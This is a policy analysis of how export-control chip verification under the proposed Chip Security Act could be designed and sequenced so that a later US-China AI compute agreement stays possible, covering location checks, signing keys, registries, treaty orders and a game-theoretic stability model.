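The cases also show that some forms of shared monitoring are possible. Rival states have approved one another's cameras and shared the pictures. A supplier has handed its inspections to an international body while keeping the right to resume them. Russian and American laboratories have shown each other how to check secret material without revealing the measurements. These cases don't prove that the same methods would work for AI chips, whose behaviour manufacturers can change remotely through firmware.

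We can't use these cases to calculate the chance that a shared chip system would last. If we count only the safeguards transfer as a lasting success, one of the five cases succeeded. Even if the cases were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 70%. The sample isn't random, because historians are more likely to write about famous treaties and ambitious failures than about small technical arrangements that worked.

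The causes are hard to separate too. The two largest members of Open Skies left when relations between them were generally bad, so the treaty's rules on sensors and data may have had little to do with their departure. The U-2 loan combined foreign ownership, one-sided duties and a military threat, any of which could have provoked Iraq's resistance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares three types of nuclear agreement for guidance on AI. Such comparisons can identify problems that negotiators should expect, but they cannot isolate the effect of a single clause.

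## Which early design choices keep a mutual regime possible?

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department will write the first rule to serve American enforcement. Chipmakers would then build that rule into their firmware, certificates and perhaps circuits, and sell millions of chips before any rival country discussed joint verification. A software update could later undo some of these choices, but others would last as long as the chips.

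For each choice, it helps to ask whether a government could reverse it later, at what cost, and whether a rival's engineers would accept the result after examining it.

| If the first rule... | Could a government reverse it? | What would reversal cost? | Would a rival's engineers accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| covers exports only, and not chips at home | Yes, by changing the law | Little if domestic chips have the same firmware, much more if they do not | No, because they could check nothing in the exporting country |
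| keeps the protocol secret instead of publishing it | Yes | A security review, and repairs to any flaws that outsiders find | No |
| fixes one signing authority, with no room to add or replace any | Not in chips whose circuits hold a permanent key | New chips | No |
| relies on software or firmware, not new hardware | Yes, but only in new chips | A redesign lasting two to three years | For trials, but probably not for a treaty |
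| uses a message format that can carry only a location | Yes, by updating chips and servers | Several years of running two formats side by side | Yes for a rule about location, no for a rule about use |
| lets someone disable chips remotely, instead of only verifying | Yes, but the change is hard to prove | Inspection or replacement of the chips | No, unless they shared control of it |
| creates a full government registry, instead of answering limited queries | Only in part, because copies of the data remain | No payment can recall the copies | No, if the exporting state holds it |
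| has no scheduled review | Yes, through new legislation | Perhaps years of delay | Only if they expected never to need changes |

The House Rules Committee's June text settles only the coverage and the review dates. It allows software, hardware and audits, permits a registry without requiring one, and does not mention protocols, message formats or signing keys. So the officials who write the rule would make most of these choices, probably during 2027.

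### How long would the first chips matter?

A new rule may not reach the installed base, which is all the chips already sold and in use. Suppose the total computing power in use grows by a factor *g* each year, and all the old chips stay in use. After *t* years, chips sold before the change make up this share of the total:

1/*g*ᵗ = *g*⁻ᵗ

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. This is the growth rate of sales, but the total's growth rate approaches it if sales grow steadily. If yearly sales are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, the running totals are 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4, and the last total is 2.6 times the one before. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. An older Epoch AI estimate put growth in total capacity since 2022 higher, at about 3.3 times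 a year.

| Yearly growth, *g* | Old chips' share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The slowest rate is hypothetical, but it could apply to a country that export controls had largely cut off from new chips. Old chips would remain important there for much longer than in the world as a whole.

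Sales figures are also an imperfect measure of how many chips are in use. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that its AMD figures count chips sold, some of which may not be running yet. Owners also retire chips. If they scrapped a tenth of the old ones each year, the 6% in the table would be just under 5%.

Chips made before the design change quickly become a small share of the total, but they can still supply a large amount of computing power. If 20 million chips were in use when the design changed, and all of them still worked three years later, they could supply 14.4 billion chip-hours in 30 days. That is enough for 14,400 training runs of a million chip-hours each, the size of the smallest forbidden run in the earlier compute-accounting example. A treaty that forbids runs above a fixed size would therefore still have to deal with these older chips.

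The same calculation shows why the first rule matters so much. If the president signs the bill at the end of 2026, three years could pass between the first rule and a stronger one. At *g* = 2.5, chips sold in that time would provide 94% of the world's computing power by the end of 2030. If chipmakers used the same designs at home and abroad, most of the American chips that negotiators wanted to verify would have the design choices made in 2027.

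### What could states add to chips already sold?

A retrofit adds a capability to a chip, or to the equipment around it, after the chip is sold. The simplest retrofit for verifying location is the firmware update that Avellar and Grunewald describe, which would let chips answer timed challenges automatically. Starting with software keeps many options open because chipmakers could send out a corrected version if the first had a flaw.

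Software checks are also easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Chip Security Act, concedes that such hardware would be more robust but says it would probably need much more research. It argues that software checks would still deter smuggling, especially for large data centres, where smugglers would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. But a state that found a way to fool the software on one chip might be able to use the same method on thousands.

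Some existing hardware could help with more than location. Nvidia's H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, according to a RAND analysis discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper suggests that governments could adapt these counters, with extra logic to enforce a limit. An inspector could use the counts to check a data centre's declared workload. But the paper also cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes. Nobody has shown that the counters would stay accurate if a chip's owner tried to falsify them.

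States could also add equipment outside the chip. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the links between a chip and its memory, which carry terabytes of data a second. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and use more modular parts, so engineers could add taps there more easily. These taps would record random samples of the traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared work. They would reveal less than taps next to the chip, because much of the computation never leaves the server.

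A treaty could instead require owners to switch off the chips that inspectors cannot verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes this and would have inspectors or approved equipment continually confirm that the chips stayed off. The installed-base calculation suggests that, at *g* = 2.5, switching off all the old chips one year after a change of design would remove roughly 40% of the world's computing power. Waiting three years would reduce the loss to about 6%, which governments might accept. They would still have to find any old chips that owners had hidden.

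None of these retrofits gives an old chip a stronger root of trust or a tamper-proof enclosure. The June text leaves room to require these features in new chips later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends starting research on such hardware as soon as possible so that it is ready when states need it. The government could fund that research while software checks are already running, so it would not have to delay the first rule.

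### Room for other signing keys

A permanent signing key is the hardest of these choices to undo, because the states would have to replace every chip that holds it. An H100 costs more than $20,000, according to You and colleagues, so replacing 100,000 of them with similar chips would cost over $2 billion.

Leaving room for other keys takes little storage by comparison, because a chip needs to store only a digital fingerprint of each public key. Eight fingerprints of 48 bytes each would take up 384 bytes. The Commerce Department could require several of these slots in new designs and let Nvidia use one while the rest stayed empty. American enforcement would work as before. States that later agreed on threshold custody could fill the empty slots and cancel Nvidia's sole authority.

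The key slots would need their own protection. If Nvidia's key were enough to fill them, a thief who stole it could add another key and keep control even after Nvidia cancelled the stolen one. The chip could also require its owner's approval before adding a key, as Caliptra does for firmware. A rival's engineers would want proof that nobody could restore a cancelled key, and a permanently burned fuse would give better proof than a setting in rewritable memory.

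Control of the keys also affects how far a foreign buyer can trust a promise that chips will have no kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the bill only says that it does not require them. Even an actual ban would give the buyer limited assurance as long as one company could sign an update that added a kill switch.

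That possibility is already part of the American debate. Representative Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act's Democratic co-sponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If the requirement applied to chips already sold, buyers who had accepted a location check could also need Washington's permission to keep using their chips.

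Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse make a serious argument that a verification system should prevent forbidden computations, because penalties afterwards may come too late if AI causes a catastrophe. The draft treaty would let an international council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. In both proposals, several states would share the power that an American operating licence might give to one government.

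Starting a national mandate with verification alone is therefore safer. If rivals later wanted a shared power to stop chips, they could add it through an update they all approved. Removing an existing American power to stop chips would be harder, because China would need proof that no hidden version remained. Chip companies also have their own reasons to avoid a disabling feature. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* says earlier proposals for geofencing and kill switches met strong industry resistance over cost, reliability and foreign sales.

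### Should the rule cover chips at home?

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. If future sales followed the same pattern, an American mandate for exports could cover at most 28% of the computing power sold. About 10% has gone to China, including Chinese-made chips, which an American mandate would not cover.

Excluding American data centres is a bigger problem for a rival than any detail of the protocol. Even if Chinese engineers examined every line of the firmware and found nothing wrong, their government would still receive no evidence about chips in Virginia. China would accept checks on the chips it imports and receive only those chips in return.

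Congress could extend the mandate to domestic chips by amending the law, but the technical work required would depend on what chipmakers had done by then. If Nvidia had left the location function out of its domestic firmware, it would have to update chips in thousands of American machines. If it had used the same firmware everywhere and switched the function off in the United States, it would only have to change a setting.

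The June text directs the Secretary of Commerce to develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of the mechanisms. The Commerce Department could use these incentives to encourage common firmware, and they need not be limited to exports. American owners might fear that the government would later activate a dormant function, and foreign buyers have a similar fear about Nvidia's firmware. Both groups would benefit from published code and clear limits on who could activate such a function.

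An export-only rule could also change the market in ways Congress could not easily reverse. In 1998 Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the American arms export rules, known as ITAR. Foreign manufacturers responded by building supply chains without American parts and advertising "ITAR-free" satellites. A former congressman who voted for the measure recounts this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

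He uses the example to oppose all three chip bills, but it is only loosely comparable to a location check. The satellite rule imposed strict licensing on a whole product, while a check might need only a firmware update. The example is more useful as a warning about delay, since foreign companies would have little reason to abandon a new supply chain just because Congress changed its mind.

Chinese companies are already building their own supply chain. According to Townhall, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. A mutual regime would have to cover those chips, and Beijing would probably expect to check American chips in exchange.

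### What should a chip report, and to whom?

A location check would miss remote use of a chip, which is among the activities American officials most want to stop. Before November's rule on remote access, Chinese companies could use restricted chips through data centres in other countries, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). A chip in Malaysia could pass every location check while a company in China used it over the internet.

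The Commerce Department may therefore want later versions of the mechanism to report who is using a chip or what it is computing. The June text is already a step in that direction, because the Secretary must use the first assessment to look for ways to detect chips that someone has "illegally diverted or accessed".

Foreign buyers are likely to distrust broader reporting. An earlier version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what chips were running. The Information Technology Industry Council argued in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even mentioning such a requirement would increase concerns about American technology. The council's members include Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), so it has an interest in the outcome.

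Engineers could leave room for new types of claim without collecting extra information at first. Each signed message could include a number for the type of claim, followed by the claim. Type 1 might mean that the chip answered the server, while type 2, which states could define later, might give the amount of computing used for a training run. A server that did not recognise type 2 could still check the signature and ignore the claim. To reassure owners, the chip could send a new type of claim only after the owner had approved it.

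The registry needs similar care because nobody can take back information that another government has copied. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry, which would help investigators notice missing chips. But a list of every chip's address and user would also be valuable to a spy, so the Commerce Department could choose a system that stored less.

One alternative would be to answer only an agreed question, such as whether chip 4711 was in a permitted country. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a chip's location if the asker can choose the questions. Ten questions that each halve the remaining possibilities can identify one site among 1,024. The rule would therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

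Inspectors would also need a way to catch a registry keeper that changed the records. When the keeper entered a chip's address, it could add a long random number and publish a digital fingerprint of the two together. An inspector could later ask to see one entry and check it against the published fingerprint, which would not match if the keeper had changed the address. The random number would prevent a spy from discovering the address by computing fingerprints for every known data centre.

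The chip could run some checks internally and report only the result. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour this because governments might reject chips that "call home" with details of their work. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These proofs currently need too much computing for most AI tasks, but a later version of the mechanism could use them if the message format had room for new claims.

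### Would openness slow enforcement?

Supporters of quick enforcement have reason to worry about a long design process. Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If smuggling explains most of the gap, this one route carried about $1.6 billion of chips a year.

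In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) complains of AI chips that "we have no idea where they go" and calls timed location checks one of the most promising answers. On this view, inviting foreign experts to review the protocol for these checks would give smugglers more time, and publishing it would teach them how to cheat.

Delay would also make a later agreement harder. At *g* = 2.5, chips sold during a one-year delay would make up 60% of the world's computing power at the end of that year. Any that chipmakers could not retrofit would lack a mechanism that a treaty could use. Supporters of a mutual regime therefore have their own reason to want working checks soon.

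Most of the choices that keep an agreement possible don't need a foreign government's consent. In its first rule, the Commerce Department could publish the protocol, leave room in the message format and limit the registry. Chipmakers could add new keys through firmware updates where the existing key is replaceable, and include spare key slots in their next designs where it isn't. Foreign experts could examine the system while American officials are already using it.

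Publishing the protocol would give smugglers only limited help. They would learn how the server timed a reply, but they still could not make a signal travel faster from Shanghai to Osaka or sign a reply without the chip's key. Publication could reveal a programming mistake that a smuggler might exploit before the chipmaker fixed it. Officials could reduce that risk by hiring testers before release. They could also keep secret when checks will happen and which chips will be inspected, because those measures depend on surprise.

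It is also doubtful that technical design is the main cause of slow enforcement. According to Infobae, Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the bill's requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster says the representatives never put it in writing.

The Megaspeed case gives better evidence. According to NPR, the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that they began investigating the company in 2024 and visited it in 2025. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put the company on its trade blacklist until November 2026. A faster location check might have revealed missing chips sooner, but officials would still have decided when to act.

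Speed and mutual use still conflict in some cases. Requiring new hardware, coverage of American data centres, or Chinese approval before launch could delay American enforcement for years. The first rule could go ahead without these requirements if the government scheduled a review of each decision before too many chips depended on it.

In the reviews that the June text already requires, the Secretary must consider smuggling, American technology leadership and industry feedback, but does not have to consider whether another state could verify the results. Congress could add that requirement without delaying the first rule. The Secretary could also finish the first review early, because the two-year limit is only a deadline.

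Regular reviews might not make the system more acceptable to a rival, because American officials could use them to add operating licences or collect more data, as well as to open the system to other states. China would have more reason to trust the reviews if its engineers could comment on proposed changes and the Commerce Department had to publish its reasons for rejecting their objections.

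## In what order should the steps be taken?

The United States could finish its own mandate before approaching any other state. It could instead start with a jointly designed mechanism, an offer of chips to China, or an agreement on what both countries may do with their chips. The order matters because a state that joins late must accept what others have built or persuade them to change it.

### Four possible orders

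The bills before Congress put national action first. The Chip Security Act would create an American mandate, and the MATCH Act, though it covers chipmaking machines, shows how Washington might press allies to follow. Neither bill gives China a role. Avellar and Grunewald hope that tools built for export control will serve a later AI agreement, which implies that China would join last. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* also starts with the United States and its allies. Chatham House wants like-minded states to share controls because separate national regimes leave gaps that smugglers can use, but it treats China as a target of those controls, not a future partner.

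A design-first order would begin with engineering work. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want governments to invest in "assurance technologies" before any deal exists, and to publish the whole design so that rivals can check it. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in an interview whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Better verification could make that question easier to answer. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse don't ask Congress to delay its mandate, as a strict design-first order would.

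Chatham House thinks chip controls are losing their force, which is a reason to bargain with China early, though Chatham House does not propose doing so. President Trump has suggested waiting. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he said in a November interview with Fox News that Chinese customers might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips had overtaken them. By then the offer would probably be worth less to China.

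A rule-first order would start with an agreement on what states may do, then send inspectors to check compliance, and add chip features later. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025. They want to stop companies from building AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to make it safe.

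### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement. Other powerful states might join the council later, but Scher and his colleagues want to keep it small so it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate verification, and both countries would continue gathering their own intelligence.

The main rule would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would cover new training runs no larger than some that companies have already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

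An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If each chip achieved half that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in about 23 days. Eight H100s, which fit in one server, would reach the lower limit in about 29 days. Inspectors enforcing the lower limit would therefore have to worry about single servers as well as large data centres.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Members would also track new chips from the factory and monitor how owners used them. Much of this could start without new chip features. The draft includes a staged plan for moving from present policy to the full agreement.

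Scher and his colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement, that the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that inspections might leak secrets. They still argue against waiting, because AI chips may spread and the supply chain may become less concentrated. They also expect that if the two countries stopped but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, developers in other countries would catch up within a couple of years.

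### How the orders compare

Four pressures affect the order of the steps. American leverage falls as China makes more of its own chips, distrust grows while one state runs the checks alone, early design choices become harder to change, and new hardware takes years.

| Order | American leverage | China's distrust | Design choices | Hardware time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National mandate, then allies, then China | Falls while Washington negotiates with allies | Grows while only Americans run the checks | Chipmakers settle them before China takes part | Software checks could start in about a year |
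| Joint design before any mandate | Falls while engineers work | Probably lowest, since both sides can reject a part | Stay open until both sides agree | Longest, because the checks wait for new chips |
| Chips in exchange for checks | Washington uses it before it falls further | Depends on whether both countries accept checks | China starts with Nvidia's existing design | Short, if existing chips and inspections are enough |
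| Rule first, then inspections, then chip features | Matters less if both governments want the rule | Lower, if both countries open their sites | Engineers can design features for an agreed rule | Inspections provide evidence in the meantime |

The national-first order lets officials begin without anyone else's consent. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that ping-based location checks were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae. But American companies would bear the commercial risk until allies adopted similar rules. Industry executives say compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

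One-sided measures can also spoil talks on other subjects. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to AI chips, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, HeadTopics reports. The ministry may react more strongly to a device that reports to American servers than it did to this licensing rule.

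A strict design-first order would avoid much of that distrust, but chipmakers would keep selling chips without a mechanism while engineers worked on the design. The interim standard that Aarne and Petrie expect would shorten that period. Governments could also fund a joint design while an American mandate was in force.

An early bargain depends on Washington having something to offer. According to Lau and colleagues, the latest version of the AI Overwatch Act would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If Congress passes it, American negotiators could offer only older chips unless Congress changed the law again.

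The rule-first order has a technical weakness. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and schedule visits according to how long it would need to make enough for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that a computation leaves no comparable physical trace, and that nobody can predict AI progress well enough to set a similar schedule. Inspectors could count and locate chips from the start, but they would depend heavily on the owner's records to learn what the chips had computed. It would therefore make sense for an inspection agreement to begin with declarations of where chips are, and to add limits on training once better evidence is available.

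Governments can combine parts of these orders. The United States could run its own location checks while its engineers test an open design with Chinese colleagues and its diplomats negotiate inspections. None of this work has to wait for the rest. But if China can influence the design only after everything else is finished, the result will be close to the national-first order.

### Would states stay in an agreement?

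Appendix B of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models an agreement as a game between two powers. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. If one discovers the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race for a decisive lead in AI.

If both states keep the agreement, each receives a payoff of 1. A state that loses the race receives 0, and both receive 0 if the race ends in a catastrophe. The model has three other quantities:

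- *U*, the value of winning the race without a catastrophe
- *d*, the probability that a race ends in catastrophe
- *q*, the probability that the first state to cheat wins the race

On average, cheating is worth *U* × (1 − *d*) × *q*. A state does better by staying in if

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1 as an example. The condition becomes 1.35*q* < 1, so a state should stay unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning after it cheats.

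Both inputs are rough judgements. Setting *U* at 1.5 is a compromise between two values: perhaps 2 to 10 for a state that wants as much territory and wealth as possible, and near 1 for a state content with its present position. For *d*, Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher figure because a race without coordination would presumably be more dangerous.

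| Value of winning, *U* | Chance of catastrophe, *d* | A state should stay if its chance of winning, *q*, is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. At *U* = 3, cheating is worthwhile even for a state with a less than 50% chance of winning.

Aarne and Petrie mistakenly write that if *d* is greater than 1/*U*, a state should stay in the agreement whatever its chance of winning. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. The two thresholds are the same at *U* = 2 but differ at higher values. If *U* = 3 and *d* = 0.4, the paper's threshold implies that the agreement is stable, yet a state with a 90% chance of winning would receive 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62 by cheating. The error does not affect the 74% example.

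#### What verification changes

In the model, verification lowers *q*. If the other state notices a violation quickly, it can respond before the cheater builds a large lead, and *q* stays close to 50%. A simple check that finds violations early may therefore improve stability more than a better one introduced years later.

Systems that only verify compliance would leave both states with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, they could start forbidden work at once. Chips that enforce the rules would prevent this, but they would raise *q* for any state that found a way around them.

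#### Joining is harder for the leader

The same calculation applies to a state deciding whether to join, except that one side may already be ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement. In the main example, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, so it would refuse an equal agreement, which is worth 1. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20% instead of 10%, racing would be worth only 0.96 and it would accept. Aarne and Petrie add that the weaker side could offer concessions. In the main example, any concession worth more than 0.08 to the leader would be enough.

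This complicates the argument for bargaining while American leverage is high. In the example, a leader accepts equal terms only after its chance of winning falls below 74%. The weaker side, with a 20% chance, would receive only 0.27 by racing and might accept quite unequal terms. So an early bargain is more likely to favour the United States, while a later one might be more equal. China would have less reason to keep an unequal agreement after its own chips improved.

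#### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie's model gives losing to a human rival and suffering a catastrophe the same value, 0, though they acknowledge that states would probably prefer to lose. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74% to about 68%. Cheating would be somewhat more attractive, but the result would still hold.

The model also treats winning, catastrophe and cheating as all or nothing. In practice, a state might refuse one inspection, research ways to defeat the chips, or run a secret data centre, and its rival would not necessarily abandon the agreement over a refused inspection. Aarne and Petrie think states could recover from a small violation if the cheater accepted more intrusive inspections for a time. But discovering one hidden data centre would make other states wonder how many more there were.

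Aarne and Petrie expect their basic conclusions to hold in a more realistic model. However, their game has only two players and does not represent calendar time, so it cannot show whether allies should join before China or how long a design should take. Its numbers also do not prove that a real agreement would last.

### What was on the agenda at the end of 2026?

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements. The announcement followed weeks of calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation.

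Some leaders of AI companies have acknowledged the danger of a race. Scher and his colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. They think developers who share such fears face a collective action problem, because a company that stopped alone would expect the others to continue. Verification tools could help, but a call for regulation or a slower pace does not commit anyone to checks on chips.

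Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and human control of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

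Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. Trump and Xi agreed to write an "action plan" for relations between their countries, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. It is also unclear whether officials held the formal dialogue session that both governments had promised for November.

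Chips were therefore a source of friction between the two governments, and chip verification was not on their published agenda. The plan to compare testing methods comes closest, because engineers could use it to discuss how one side might confirm the other's test results. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said the leaders might prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. A small joint trial of location checks, like the seismologists' trials, would also be an easier start than a treaty.

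The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The new Congress takes office on 3 January, with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Senior Democrats have promised investigations of Nvidia and the Trump administration. Representative Foster's planned licensing bill could make joint verification harder for China to accept.

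The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may be a more promising venue. It has more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write AI bills, and says it aims to reduce AI's dangers and preserve American leadership. It could ask the Commerce Department to consider verification by other countries without creating a new programme.

Congress could still drop the Chip Security Act from the defence bill. A year earlier, it left another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the final text after Jensen Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times. But Senate Majority Leader John Thune said new limits on chip exports were very likely this time.

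### One possible timetable

The dates below are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that on 31 December 2026 the president signs a defence bill containing the June text of the Chip Security Act and the House version of the MATCH Act, and that officials use all the time the law allows. Officials could move faster because, as Rehman points out, the deadlines are only upper limits.

| Date | American step | Who could take part | What they would lose by missing it |
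|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2027 | The Commerce Department studies mechanisms | Allied engineers could test prototypes, and standards bodies could draft message formats | A chance to influence the report before its recommendations limit the rule |
| 27 September to 31 December 2027 | The department considers comments and finishes the rule | Foreign companies and agencies could ask for published protocols and room for other keys | Changes before chipmakers build their firmware around the rule |
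| 2028 | American checks are in use | American and Chinese engineers could run a joint trial | Evidence for the first assessment about what a rival would trust |
| 31 December 2028 | The first assessment of stronger mechanisms is due | Allies and China could propose a joint specification | Probably a year, until the next assessment |
| 31 December 2030 | The last date for a requirement based on that assessment | Several states could require chips built to the specification | More years of chips that only one state can verify fully |

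Allies would have the most influence in the first half of 2027. The Commerce Department's report on chip mechanisms would be due on 29 July and the MATCH Act's deadline for allies would be 28 August. American officials would therefore be deciding how to check AI chips while asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict chipmaking machines. In return, they could offer those governments a say in the chip rule. If they handled the two issues separately, they might ask the allies to accept an American chip mechanism soon after a dispute over machines.

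Standards bodies would need to start in January. Only 95 days would separate the proposed and final rules, and Caliptra's designers took about 16 months to go from a first public draft to version 1.0. If the engineers could not finish in time, the department could adopt a simple published format and let a standards body manage later versions.

China could join the United States in a small trial before either government agreed to a treaty. In 2028, for example, engineers from each side might use their own servers to time replies from 100 commercial chips in each country and another 100 in Singapore. They would publish the method and compare the results, but the results would not determine who could buy chips. Without the trial, the U.S. Commerce Department would have to guess which evidence Chinese engineers would accept.

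The end of 2028 could offer a better chance for a bargain. The period Trump suggested for selling Blackwell chips to China would begin around November of that year. Unlike the H200, Blackwell chips already work with Nvidia's attestation tool, so the United States could offer them with location checks and joint inspections without waiting for new hardware. But the first assessment would be due three weeks before the next president took office, and a new administration might reject the offer. An AI Overwatch Act that still covered Blackwell chips would also prevent the offer.

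The time needed to redesign chips makes these dates tight. If a redesign takes three years, chipmakers must know the joint specification by the end of 2027 to sell the new chips at the end of 2030. Waiting for the first assessment would delay those chips by a year, to the end of 2031. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and old chips stay in use, that delay would raise the share of computing power supplied by chips without the joint design from 16% to 40% at the end of 2032.

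Congress would have other chances to change course, because it passes a defence bill every year. In late 2027, in time for the first assessment, it could direct the Secretary to examine whether other states could verify the mechanism's results. The two governments could also agree on inspections in any year. But if inspections started after 2030, inspectors would have many more chips to find, and most of those might accept only an American company's keys.
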